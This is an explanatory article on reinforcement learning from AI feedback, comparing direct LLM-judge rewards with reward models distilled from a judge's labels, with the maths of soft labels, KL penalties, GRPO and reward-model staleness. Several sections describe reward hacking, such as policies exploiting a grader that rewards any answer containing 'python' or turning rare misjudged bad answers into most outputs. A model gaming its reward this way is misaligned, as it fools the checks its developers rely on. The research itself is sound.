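# Using a language model judge directly as the reward, or training a reward model on its labels

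## Two ways to turn a language model's judgments into a reward

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Its developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then to imitate good answers to instructions. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical score for each, and is adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

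Software can check and score a sum or a computer program, but not a summary or a piece of advice. For those, developers have traditionally relied on people to compare pairs of answers. People can't rate every answer during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single number. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a language model replaces the human raters, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A language model that scores or compares answers is a judge, and a "prompted judge" works from written instructions alone, with no training for the task.

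A language model judge, unlike a panel of human raters, can keep up with training, so a developer can use its verdicts in two ways. One is to treat them like human verdicts, collecting a batch once, training a reward model on it, and using that model's scores as a distilled reward. The other is to skip the reward model and query the judge on each answer as the policy produces it, which gives a direct reward.

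The distilled method came first. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model label pairs of answers for harmlessness according to written principles, then trained a reward model on those labels and human labels for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran both methods at Google and gave the direct method its usual name, "direct RLAIF". They also described training a reward model on a judge's labels as a kind of distillation, the standard term for training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

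### The training loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt $x$ from a stored collection. The policy, written $\pi$, produces an answer $y$. Something returns a reward $r(x,y)$ for the finished answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. The simplest adjustment, an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

$$(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

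where $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. The gradient term is the direction that makes this particular answer more likely. If the answer scored above the baseline, the policy moves that way; if below, it moves the opposite way. Then the loop starts again with a slightly different policy.

The algorithm works the same way whatever produced $r$, so the two methods can use the same prompts, policy and update rule and differ only in where $r$ comes from.

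### The distilled reward

The first step is to gather pairs of answers to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues sampled them from the model they would later train with reinforcement learning. They guessed that the reward model would then be trained on answers similar to the ones it had to score, at least early in reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues labelled existing public datasets, including 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

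In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge's prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the source text and two numbered candidates, and ended with "Preferred Response=". The experimenters took the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2" and normalized them to sum to one. In this approach, called pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one.

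Pairwise judges are known to have position bias, in which the order of the candidates outweighs their content. Lee and colleagues measured it in three versions of Google's PaLM 2 model by presenting each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counting how often the judge chose the same position both times. The largest version did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the largest chose the first candidate 94% of the time, while the other two chose the second 91% and 99% of the time, so no fixed correction would have worked for all three.

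The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other, but their average is 0.6, a mild preference for A that no longer depends on the order. Averaging cancels a consistent bias toward one position, but it cannot recover information the judge never used, so a judge that mostly follows position will yield labels close to an uninformative 0.5.

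A label such as 0.6 to 0.4 is a soft label. A hard label would round it to 1 and 0. To see what the difference does, take the standard loss for reward models, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the model of comparisons says that A wins with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a hard label in favor of A the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$. With a soft label $p$ for A, and $\Delta$ for the difference $r_A - r_B$, it becomes

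$$L = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, which is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.6$, the loss is lowest at a difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, about 0.41. Widening the difference beyond that raises the loss, from 0.67 at the optimum to 0.93 at a difference of 2. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the scores apart as strongly for a pair the judge found nearly even as for a pair where one answer was plainly bad.

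The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those scores doesn't change the loss, so a reward model's score has no absolute meaning. The scores can be used to rank answers to the same prompt and to estimate how much better one is than another.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated (choices given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time). The advantage disappeared when they had the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probability of that option close to 1, and policies trained on these labels drifted toward extreme responses. Their fix was to clamp every probability to between 40% and 60%. By the formula above, this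 limits the target score difference for any single pair to 0.41. A looser clamp, from 20% to 80%, allows a difference of up to $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and helped less.

Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them, with no further use of the judge. The policy learns from its own current answers, but the reward model learned from answers written before training started. The distilled method is often described as training on old data, which is true only of the reward model. As training continues, the policy's answers look less like the ones the reward model learned from, and its scores become less accurate. Lee and colleagues call this loss of accuracy staleness. A developer can counter it by retraining the reward model from time to time on new answers, which requires another round of labelling and training.

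### The direct reward

Here the judge scores each fresh answer by itself, which is pointwise judging. Lee and colleagues told it that it was an expert rater and asked for a score from 1 to 10, with 1 for an awful summary and 10 for a perfect one. Again they used probabilities in place of the written output. They took the likelihood of each of the ten possible scores, normalized these to sum to one, and computed the mean:

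$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y).$$

Suppose the judge puts probability 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. The weighted mean is $1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1$. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the score to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes $2 \times (7.1 - 1)/9 - 1$, or about 0.36, which is the reward.

The weighted mean matters because a judge that wrote down only its most likely whole-number score would give 7 to this answer and to many other decent ones, and the policy would get the same reward for all of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the same expected score, on a scale from 0 to 9, for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists two practical drawbacks of having a judge write out a score: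 the extra text slows training, and the output sometimes contains no valid score.

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, so it cannot favor a response for being shown first or second, as a pairwise judge can. But it must score consistently, so that a 7 means the same thing for every response, which pairwise comparison does not require.

Lee and colleagues proposed the direct method mainly to avoid the staleness that comes from training a reward model on the policy's early answers. A judge that never trained on those answers can't go out of date in that way, though it can still misjudge answers at any stage of training. In their trials, the direct method did as well as the distilled method or better. In their dialogue experiment, the judge had the same weights as the policy at the start of training, so a judge doesn't have to be larger than the model it scores, or even a different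 model.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Any reward, distilled or direct, has errors, and a policy that trains on it long enough may learn to exploit them instead of improving its answers, which is called reward hacking. The traditional safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training keeps a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Averaged over the policy's own answers, that logarithm is the divergence. Lee and colleagues weighted the two parts as $(1-\beta)$ times the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, with $\beta = 0.05$. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference to write a certain answer, the logarithm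 is about 3.0 and the penalty 0.15, so the reward of 0.36 from the example above shrinks to about 0.19. The penalty grows without limit for text that the reference would almost never produce, and high-scoring nonsense is usually text of this kind. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out after finding no benefit. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) report in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, since extended, that the developers of two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, also dropped it.

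### Comparing answers within a group

The baseline $b$ in the update rule has to come from somewhere. In the older algorithms it came from a value model, yet another network, often about as large as the policy, that learned to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced it with something much cheaper, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 64 in their experiments and eight in many later ones. Each answer's advantage, the number that stands in for $r - b$ in the update, is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s_r$:

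$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}.$$

Four answers with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 receive advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO applies any KL term outside this calculation.

Much of the later literature uses GRPO, whose formula removes any constant shift or change of scale, so it makes no difference whether the judge's 7.1 is entered as 7.1 or as 0.36. This also suits reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. But the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts, for each way of prompting a judge, how many pairs of answers within a group tie and how many groups have uniform scores. Using expected scores breaks such ties but can exaggerate small differences.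 Three answers scored 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as large as if the judge had seen a real difference. Wang and colleagues report that OLMo 3's developers skip the division by the standard deviation to avoid this inflation.

Pointwise judges also suit GRPO better. Scoring eight answers takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues say they mainly use pointwise scores because of this growth in computation.

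### Online preferences

A variant of the direct method keeps pairwise judging but drops the numerical reward. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, often generated by another model, but Guo and colleagues generate new pairs throughout training. At each step, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt in a batch of 128, the judge picks the better answer in each pair (averaging over both orders), and the policy is updated on those comparisons before it generates the next batch.

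With $y^+$ for the winner and $y^-$ for the loser, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss for a hard label, but it replaces each score with $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and the reference serves the purpose of the KL penalty. At the start all the ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used, the loss falls only to about 0.63, so training can still reduce it much further.

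The loss uses the judge's choice but not its confidence, so a pair the judge split 51 to 49 counts as much as one it split 95 to 5. Soft labels keep this information in the distilled method. Guo and colleagues also tried two other losses of the same family in the loop, IPO and SLiC. For all three losses, human raters preferred the online version to the version with fixed pairs.

A reward model can replace the judge in this loop, and some earlier methods used one. Whether the reward is direct therefore depends on whether the judge or a reward model labels the pairs, not on whether the method uses a DPO-type loss.

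### When the judge runs

| Method | Judge calls before training | Judge calls during training | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled reward | Two per stored pair, one in each order | None | The reward model's score |
| Direct reward | None | One per fresh answer | The judge's score |
| Online preferences | None | Two per fresh pair, one in each order | The judge's choice |

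The counts exclude any reasoning the judge writes before giving its judgment. They cover only one round of labeling, and each retraining of the reward model adds a new batch to the first row.

In the distilled method, the number of calls to the judge depends on the size of the labelled dataset, and longer training adds none. Lee and colleagues conclude that a developer could use a very large judge with this method, since it labels each pair only once. In the other two methods, the number of calls grows with every training step. Guo and colleagues saw a change in the policy's behavior after about 2,000 steps of 128 prompts each. That is roughly 256,000 pairs, or about half a million calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

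### Copying a judge and choosing an output format

Descriptions of these methods often conflate two choices. The first is whether to use the judge directly or train a second model on its verdicts to stand in for it. The second is whether the model that does the scoring writes text or outputs only a number. A reward model need not be a copy of a judge, and a language model that scores responses can be one. This is easy to miss because the classic distilled reward comes from a copy that outputs a number, while the classic direct reward comes from an ordinary language model.

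Researchers still train reward models on a language model judge's labels. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 20,000 pairs of answers labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4, and compares the result with that of using labels from small programs that stand in for the judge. With either source of labels, the finished reward model takes an answer and returns a number.

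Liu and colleagues used a large judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to score answers from 0 to 9, and trained much smaller language models, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to write out the same scores. Some of these small judges state a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, write out their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the large judge's reasoning and scores, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. In that second stage, a small judge that predicted $\hat{s}$ when the large judge had given $s$ received a reward of $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$, so an exact match received 1 and a miss by three points about 0.89. An output with no valid score received −1.

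Using these small judges is still distillation, even though they run on every new answer during policy training and produce verdicts in text, as in the direct method. The small judge was trained on a fixed set of the large judge's verdicts, and its own verdicts can differ from those the large judge would give. The answers in that set came from a pool of other models, so the policy may produce answers unlike any the small judge was trained on. Distillation doesn't necessarily save computing power either, since the reasoning judges can use at least as much as the policy itself.

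A generative reward model is trained to judge answers by writing a verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual recipe for a pairwise one, in which the model reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if not. The training procedure is the same whether the labels come from people or from a larger language model, but the trained model copies a judge only when they come from a language model.

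Using the judge directly can also be mistaken for using a reward model, because both can give the policy a plain number. In Lee and colleagues' direct method, the training code reads the probabilities the judge assigns to ten possible scores and computes the mean score, without the judge writing any text. No second model is trained to imitate the judge.

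## What theory predicts about copying errors and outdated reward models

A distilled reward has two sources of error. The judge may prefer the worse answer, and the reward model trained on its labels may fail to reproduce the judge's preference. A direct reward has only the judge's error. But the two errors in a distilled reward can cancel as well as add, so under some conditions the reward model is more accurate than the judge.

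### How the two errors combine

Take a judge that picks the better of two answers 78% of the time, and a reward model that agrees with the judge on 90% of pairs. With only two options, the reward model is right when it agrees with a correct judge and also when it disagrees with a mistaken one. If its disagreements fall independently of the judge's mistakes, its accuracy is

$$0.78 \times 0.90 + 0.22 \times 0.10 = 0.724,$$

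or about 72%, so copying has cost nearly six points.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The copy's accuracy drops to 68% if it disagrees with the judge only on pairs the judge had right, and rises to 88% if it disagrees only on pairs the judge had wrong. The general worst case is 68%, where the copy's error rate against the truth equals its rate of disagreement with the judge (10%) plus the judge's own error rate (22%).

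In practice, a copy's disagreements with its judge are probably not independent of the judge's errors, because both are most common on close pairs. Suppose all the disagreements fall on pairs where the judge is right only 60% of the time. The copy is then right on 40% of those pairs, which lowers its overall accuracy by two points, to 76%.

### When a copy beats its judge

Now suppose the judge always recognizes the better answer but reports the wrong one on a random 22% of pairs. The reward model is trained on many pairs of the same kind, such as a summary that includes the main point against one that omits it, and 78% of the labels favor the complete summary. By the loss formula in the previous section, the best fit scores the complete summary higher by $\ln(0.78/0.22)$, about 1.27. The reward model therefore ranks every such pair correctly, although it agrees with only 78% of the labels.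 This doesn't take many labels, since the majority of 11 labels is right about 98% of the time.

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) proves that when a fraction $p$ of the training labels is corrupt, there is a range of $p$ in which the teacher model is right on only $100(1-p)$% of cases, while a student trained on the teacher's soft labels is right on all of them. *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (2023) found the effect in language models. A small model trained on 4,000 examples labelled by a large one outperformed the large one on new examples, mostly on those where the large model was weak. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) suggests that this happens because students fit the cleaner labels first, then use what they have learned to override some of the noisier ones.

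A language model judge doesn't flip coins, though. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when one model labels data for another, certain inputs simply get the wrong label every time, so the usual theory of random label noise doesn't apply. They replace it with a condition on neighbors. Suppose that wrongly labelled inputs have many near neighbors, such as paraphrases, with correct labels, and that the student tends to treat neighbors alike. The student then can't reproduce the teacher's mistake without also getting the neighbors wrong, which would raise its training loss. For a student that always treats neighbors alike and fits the labels closely enough, the bound is

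$$\text{error against truth} \;\le\; \text{error against teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate and $c$ measures how well the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs are connected. With $c = 0$ this is the worst case from above, and once $c$ exceeds two thirds the last term turns negative.

Their test used film reviews, with a teacher that only checked whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurred more often. On one class of review, the measured $c$ was 0.85, the teacher's error was 11% and the student's was 4%. On the other class, $c$ was 0.50, the teacher's error was 33% and the student's was 35%. The student worked from a pretrained model's representation of the text. A student that only counted words could have put all its weight on the same two words and reproduced all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

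A reward model averages away the judge's mistakes unless they follow a pattern it can learn from the text of the answers, in which case it learns that pattern too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about human raters, using the Bradley–Terry model, and the arithmetic is the same for a judge. If a bias toward bulleted lists makes the judge pick the bulleted answer over an equally good one 60% of the time instead of 50%, a reward model that fits those labels gives the bulleted answer a bonus of 0.41. More labels make the estimate of that bonus more precise but don't remove it.

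### The policy averages too

A policy trained on a direct reward also learns from many judgments, so it can average out some errors without a reward model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, call an error random if it doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer once one knows whether the answer is correct. Suppose a grader gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Random errors then shrink the average gap in reward between good and bad answers from 1 to

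$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

With both error rates at 22%, $J$ is 0.56, so training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but more weakly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also bases its theory of noisy rewards on $J$. Gupta and Joshi find that under a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, random errors lower final accuracy as well as slowing learning. A reward model that averages out the noise before policy training would avoid some of that loss.

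Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested what a policy learns from its grader. In 814 training runs, they trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader used a hash of the question and answer to accept a fixed but patternless 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, so the policy had memorized which ones were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance. Although the grader's errors were deterministic, they didn't carry over to new questions because they had no general pattern for the policy to learn.

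Patterned mistakes did spread from the judge to the policy. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The policy then refused 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on. Policies trained with the four strict judges also refused 62–95% of the capitals that their own judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges doubted the same kind of answer. Yue and Vance trained on verdicts directly, but nothing in the theory suggests that a reward model in between would have filtered out this kind of error.

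### How a reward model goes stale

Everything so far assumes that the reward model only scores answers similar to those it was trained on. Suppose the starting policy writes summaries of 30 to 60 words, and in that range the judge prefers the longer ones because they cover more of the post. The labels fit two rules equally well, "covers more of the post" and "is longer", and the reward model may learn some of each. Training the policy on the reward model's scores then pushes its summaries to 120 words. The reward model has seen no examples of that length, so it extrapolates, and the length rule keeps adding to the score. The judge, which no longer scores the answers, might well have marked the padding down.

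Guo and colleagues distinguish this gradual shift from an initial one, which arises when the labelled answers come from a model other than the starting policy. Sampling the answers from the starting policy, as Bai and colleagues did, removes only the initial shift.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that shows what matters. Let $h$ be the reward one wants to maximize, $r$ the reward used in training, $\rho$ the distribution of labelled answers and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If training reaches the exact optimum of its objective, the loss from using $r$ in place of $h$ is at most

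$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C \;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r).$$

The variance is the error one would measure on the labelled answers. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio, over all answers, of how often an optimized policy writes an answer to how often that answer occurs among the labelled ones. A reward model can have a tiny measured error and still fail badly, because $C$ becomes very large when training favors answers that almost never appeared in the labelled data.

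The theorem holds for any pair of rewards, so it applies to each of the two errors. If $h$ is the judge's score and $r$ is the reward model's, the theorem bounds the damage from copying errors, which using the judge directly avoids. If $h$ is true quality and $r$ is the judge's score, it bounds the damage from the judge's own mistakes, which affect both methods.

### Why a fresh judge can still fail

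Dandapanthula and colleagues work through a simple case. The starting policy writes a bad answer once in a thousand times. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the judge gives good answers 0 and bad ones, say, 1. On the starting policy's answers, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004, so it looks excellent. But when the policy is trained against this judge with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and about 96% of its answers are bad. This happens without a reward model or anything going out of date, because training makes the rare answers that the judge scores wrongly common.

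*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a judge whose errors cancel out on a reference set can be biased on the pairs developers select for labeling. As a policy changes during training, it shifts the mix of answers in much the same way, so biases that once canceled out can stop doing so. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement, made outside reinforcement learning, in which a grader without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

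Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers reduces the coverage factor until the policy changes again. In the summary example, the judge labels some 120-word summaries, and the reward model learns to penalize padding. But labels from the same judge can restore agreement only with that judge. In the example of the rare bad answers, its labels would reinforce the mistake. Correcting it requires labels from a better source, and those labels must cover the bad answers. A thousand expert labels on the starting policy's output would include only one bad answer on average.

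The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but how much it helps depends on the size of the worst errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and very large errors are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), the optimal policy under a KL penalty still improves true quality. If large errors are more common (a heavy tail), a policy can earn a very high reward with almost no improvement in true quality. A judge scoring from 1 to 10 can't overrate an answer by more than nine points, while a standard reward model has no maximum score. This somewhat favors using the judge directly, though a developer can also cap a reward model's scores. The example above shows that even a bounded error can be harmful.

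### Ties and noise in the judge's scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward barely varies across the answers a policy is likely to write, the policy learns slowly, however accurately the reward ranks those answers. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from a much less accurate one whose scores vary more. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that suits one model may give nearly equal scores to another's answers.

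Judges that write whole-number scores are prone to giving every answer in a group the same score. Suppose a judge gives 70% of a policy's answers an 8, 20% a 7 and 10% a 9, regardless of the prompt. About 24% of groups of four then have identical scores and produce no gradient, as do about 6% of groups of eight. Partial ties also lose information. If seven answers in a group of eight get an 8 and one gets a 7, each of the seven receives an advantage of 0.38, even if some are better than others.

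A wider scale doesn't eliminate ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it tied 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. In a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where scoring had tied but one answer was better according to the reference labels, its decisions were right 78.5% of the time. A reward model distilled from a judge usually learns from comparisons, so it receives distinctions that are lost in whole-number scores.

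The expected score that Lee and colleagues used recovers some of those distinctions without a reward model, and *TrustJudge* (2025) formally proves that it can. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found the expected score more accurate than the single most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. It also found that the distribution of scores narrows when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. For GPT-4o scoring single answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the expected score therefore helps less when the judge reasons first.

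A judge that samples its verdict also adds noise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each answer, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. But *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 98.3% agreement between repeated verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, which is a narrower question than how good the answer is overall.

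*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes how such noise affects advantages within a group. The observed gap between an answer's score and the group's mean is the true gap plus a random error, so a large enough negative error gives a good answer a negative advantage. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, an answer truly half a point above the mean of a group of eight gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time. Averaging four verdicts per answer cuts that to under 2% but requires four times as many judge calls.

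A reward model that outputs a number rarely produces exact ties, and it gives the same answer the same score each time. But small differences between its scores may be errors, which GRPO can inflate when it divides by the standard deviation. Repeatable errors are also easier to exploit than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing "python", and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A judge used directly as the reward can have the same weakness if its expected score is computed without sampling, because that score is just as repeatable.

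### Predictions for the experiments

If the methods differ mainly because the reward model becomes outdated, they should perform about equally in short runs that stay close to the starting policy, and the direct reward should perform better as training continues. The reward model's agreement with the judge should fall over the same period and recover after each retraining. If the performance gap appears in the first steps and doesn't grow, copying error or signal quality is a better explanation.

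If the judge's mistakes are mostly random, a reward model trained on enough of its labels should agree with a gold-standard evaluator at least as often as the judge does, even if the reward model and the judge disagree on many pairs. If the mistakes are mostly systematic, policies trained with either one should learn the same faults, and retraining the reward model on the same judge's labels shouldn't remove them.

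Ties and sampling noise should hurt a direct reward most when the judge gives a single whole-number score. Using the judge's expected score, or averaging several verdicts, should then close much of the gap between the direct reward and a reward model trained on the judge's labels, without changing the judge or the prompts. If it doesn't, the reward model's advantage must come from something other than a smoother signal.

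## Policies trained both ways and compared head to head

To test these predictions properly, a developer would train the same policy twice with the same prompts and algorithm, once on a judge's scores and once on the scores of a reward model trained on that judge's labels. Lee and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on one task in 2024. Most other comparisons change the judge or the training algorithm along with the source of the reward, so differences in their results can have several causes.

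### The matched comparison on summarization

The policy was trained to summarize Reddit posts. It started as PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 models in the study, fine-tuned on existing summaries. The judge was the general instruction-tuned version of the same model. It either labelled stored pairs of summaries to train a reward model of its own size or scored each new summary directly. Lee and colleagues kept the rest of the setup the same.

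To choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, the researchers took four candidates with high rewards, asked a language model to compare each one's summaries with the starting policy's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. Three human evaluators per post then ranked the summaries of different policies from best to worst, without ties. The evaluators agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a measure that reaches 1 when all rankings are identical.

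| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization: direct, small judge, against the starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Summarization: distilled, small judge, against the starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Summarization: distilled, large judge, against the starting policy | 71% | 59% |
| Summarization: direct against distilled, both with the small judge | 60% | 56% |
| Helpful dialogue: direct, small judge, against the starting policy | 66% | not given |
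| Helpful dialogue: distilled, large judge, against the starting policy | 63% | 61% |

With the same small judge, the policy trained directly on the judge's reward beat the starting policy 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with a reward model. It also won 60% of the side-by-side comparisons between the two. Both differences were statistically significant. The 60% is consistent with the other two figures, since they predict a win rate of about 57% if the evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

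The correction for length matters because reinforcement learning tends to lengthen summaries, and people often favor longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then took its prediction for summaries of equal length. They call this imperfect because it assumes the regression captures the effect of length correctly. After the correction, the direct-reward policy's win rate against the starting policy is still six points higher than the distilled policy's, but its win rate against the distilled policy drops from 60% to 56%. Lee and colleagues tested the 60% for statistical significance but not the 56%.

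More surprisingly, training the reward model on labels from a much better judge, PaLM 2 L, made little or no difference. PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, against 63% for the small judge. The policy trained with its labels beat the starting policy 71% of the time, only three points more than the policy trained with the small judge's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After the length correction, the two distilled policies tied at 59%. Using the small judge directly, by contrast, added six points.

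That comparison is indirect because evaluators did not rank the direct policy against the one distilled from the large judge. The evidence on helpful dialogue is even weaker, because the direct policy's 66% came from the small judge, the distilled policy's 63% came from the large one, and there was no distilled policy from the small judge to compare. Lee and colleagues used only the small judge for direct rewards, to save computing power, and did not try direct rewards on their third task, harmless dialogue.

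### Staleness or a change of question

Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct reward did better because it avoids copying errors and staleness. Both reasons are plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm either. Staleness would widen the gap during training, but the evaluators saw each policy at only one point. The reward model may also have been inaccurate from the start, because it learned from summaries written by other models rather than by the policy it would score.

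Copying error looks like a weak explanation here. The reward model agreed with human preferences about as often as the small judge's labels did (66% versus 63%, on different samples), so training on the labels had not obviously reduced that agreement.

A third possibility is that the direct reward won because the small judge is better at scoring summaries than at comparing them. For the distilled reward, the judge read two summaries, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. For the direct reward, it scored a single summary without written reasoning. PaLM 2 XS was very bad at comparing. When Lee and colleagues tested it with the same type of prompt that produced the labels, its choice followed the order of the summaries on more than half of pairs. Many of the averaged labels were therefore probably close to uninformative, a problem that scoring one summary at a time avoids. If this explanation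 is right, a reward model trained on the judge's 1-to-10 scores might have done just as well as the direct reward. That experiment is worth running and would need no new judge.

A change of prompt can have an effect this large. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two distilled policies that differed only in how the judge was prompted for labels. One prompt asked which summary was better. The other gave detailed criteria and asked for written reasoning, which raised the labels' agreement with human preferences from 76% to 78%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction, almost the same as the 60% and 56% for the direct policy against the distilled one.

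He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared scoring with choosing on a larger scale. They tested ten judges, each on up to three sets of human preferences, covering summaries, helpful answers and harmless answers. Each judge either scored the two answers separately, with the higher score counting as its preference, or saw both and chose one. Scores agreed with human preferences more often than choices did in all 28 comparisons. The gap was sometimes small. On summary pairs, Qwen2-7B's scores matched human preferences 67% of the time and its choices 66%. On harmlessness, the gap could be large, with GPT-4 reaching 79% for scores and 56% for choices.

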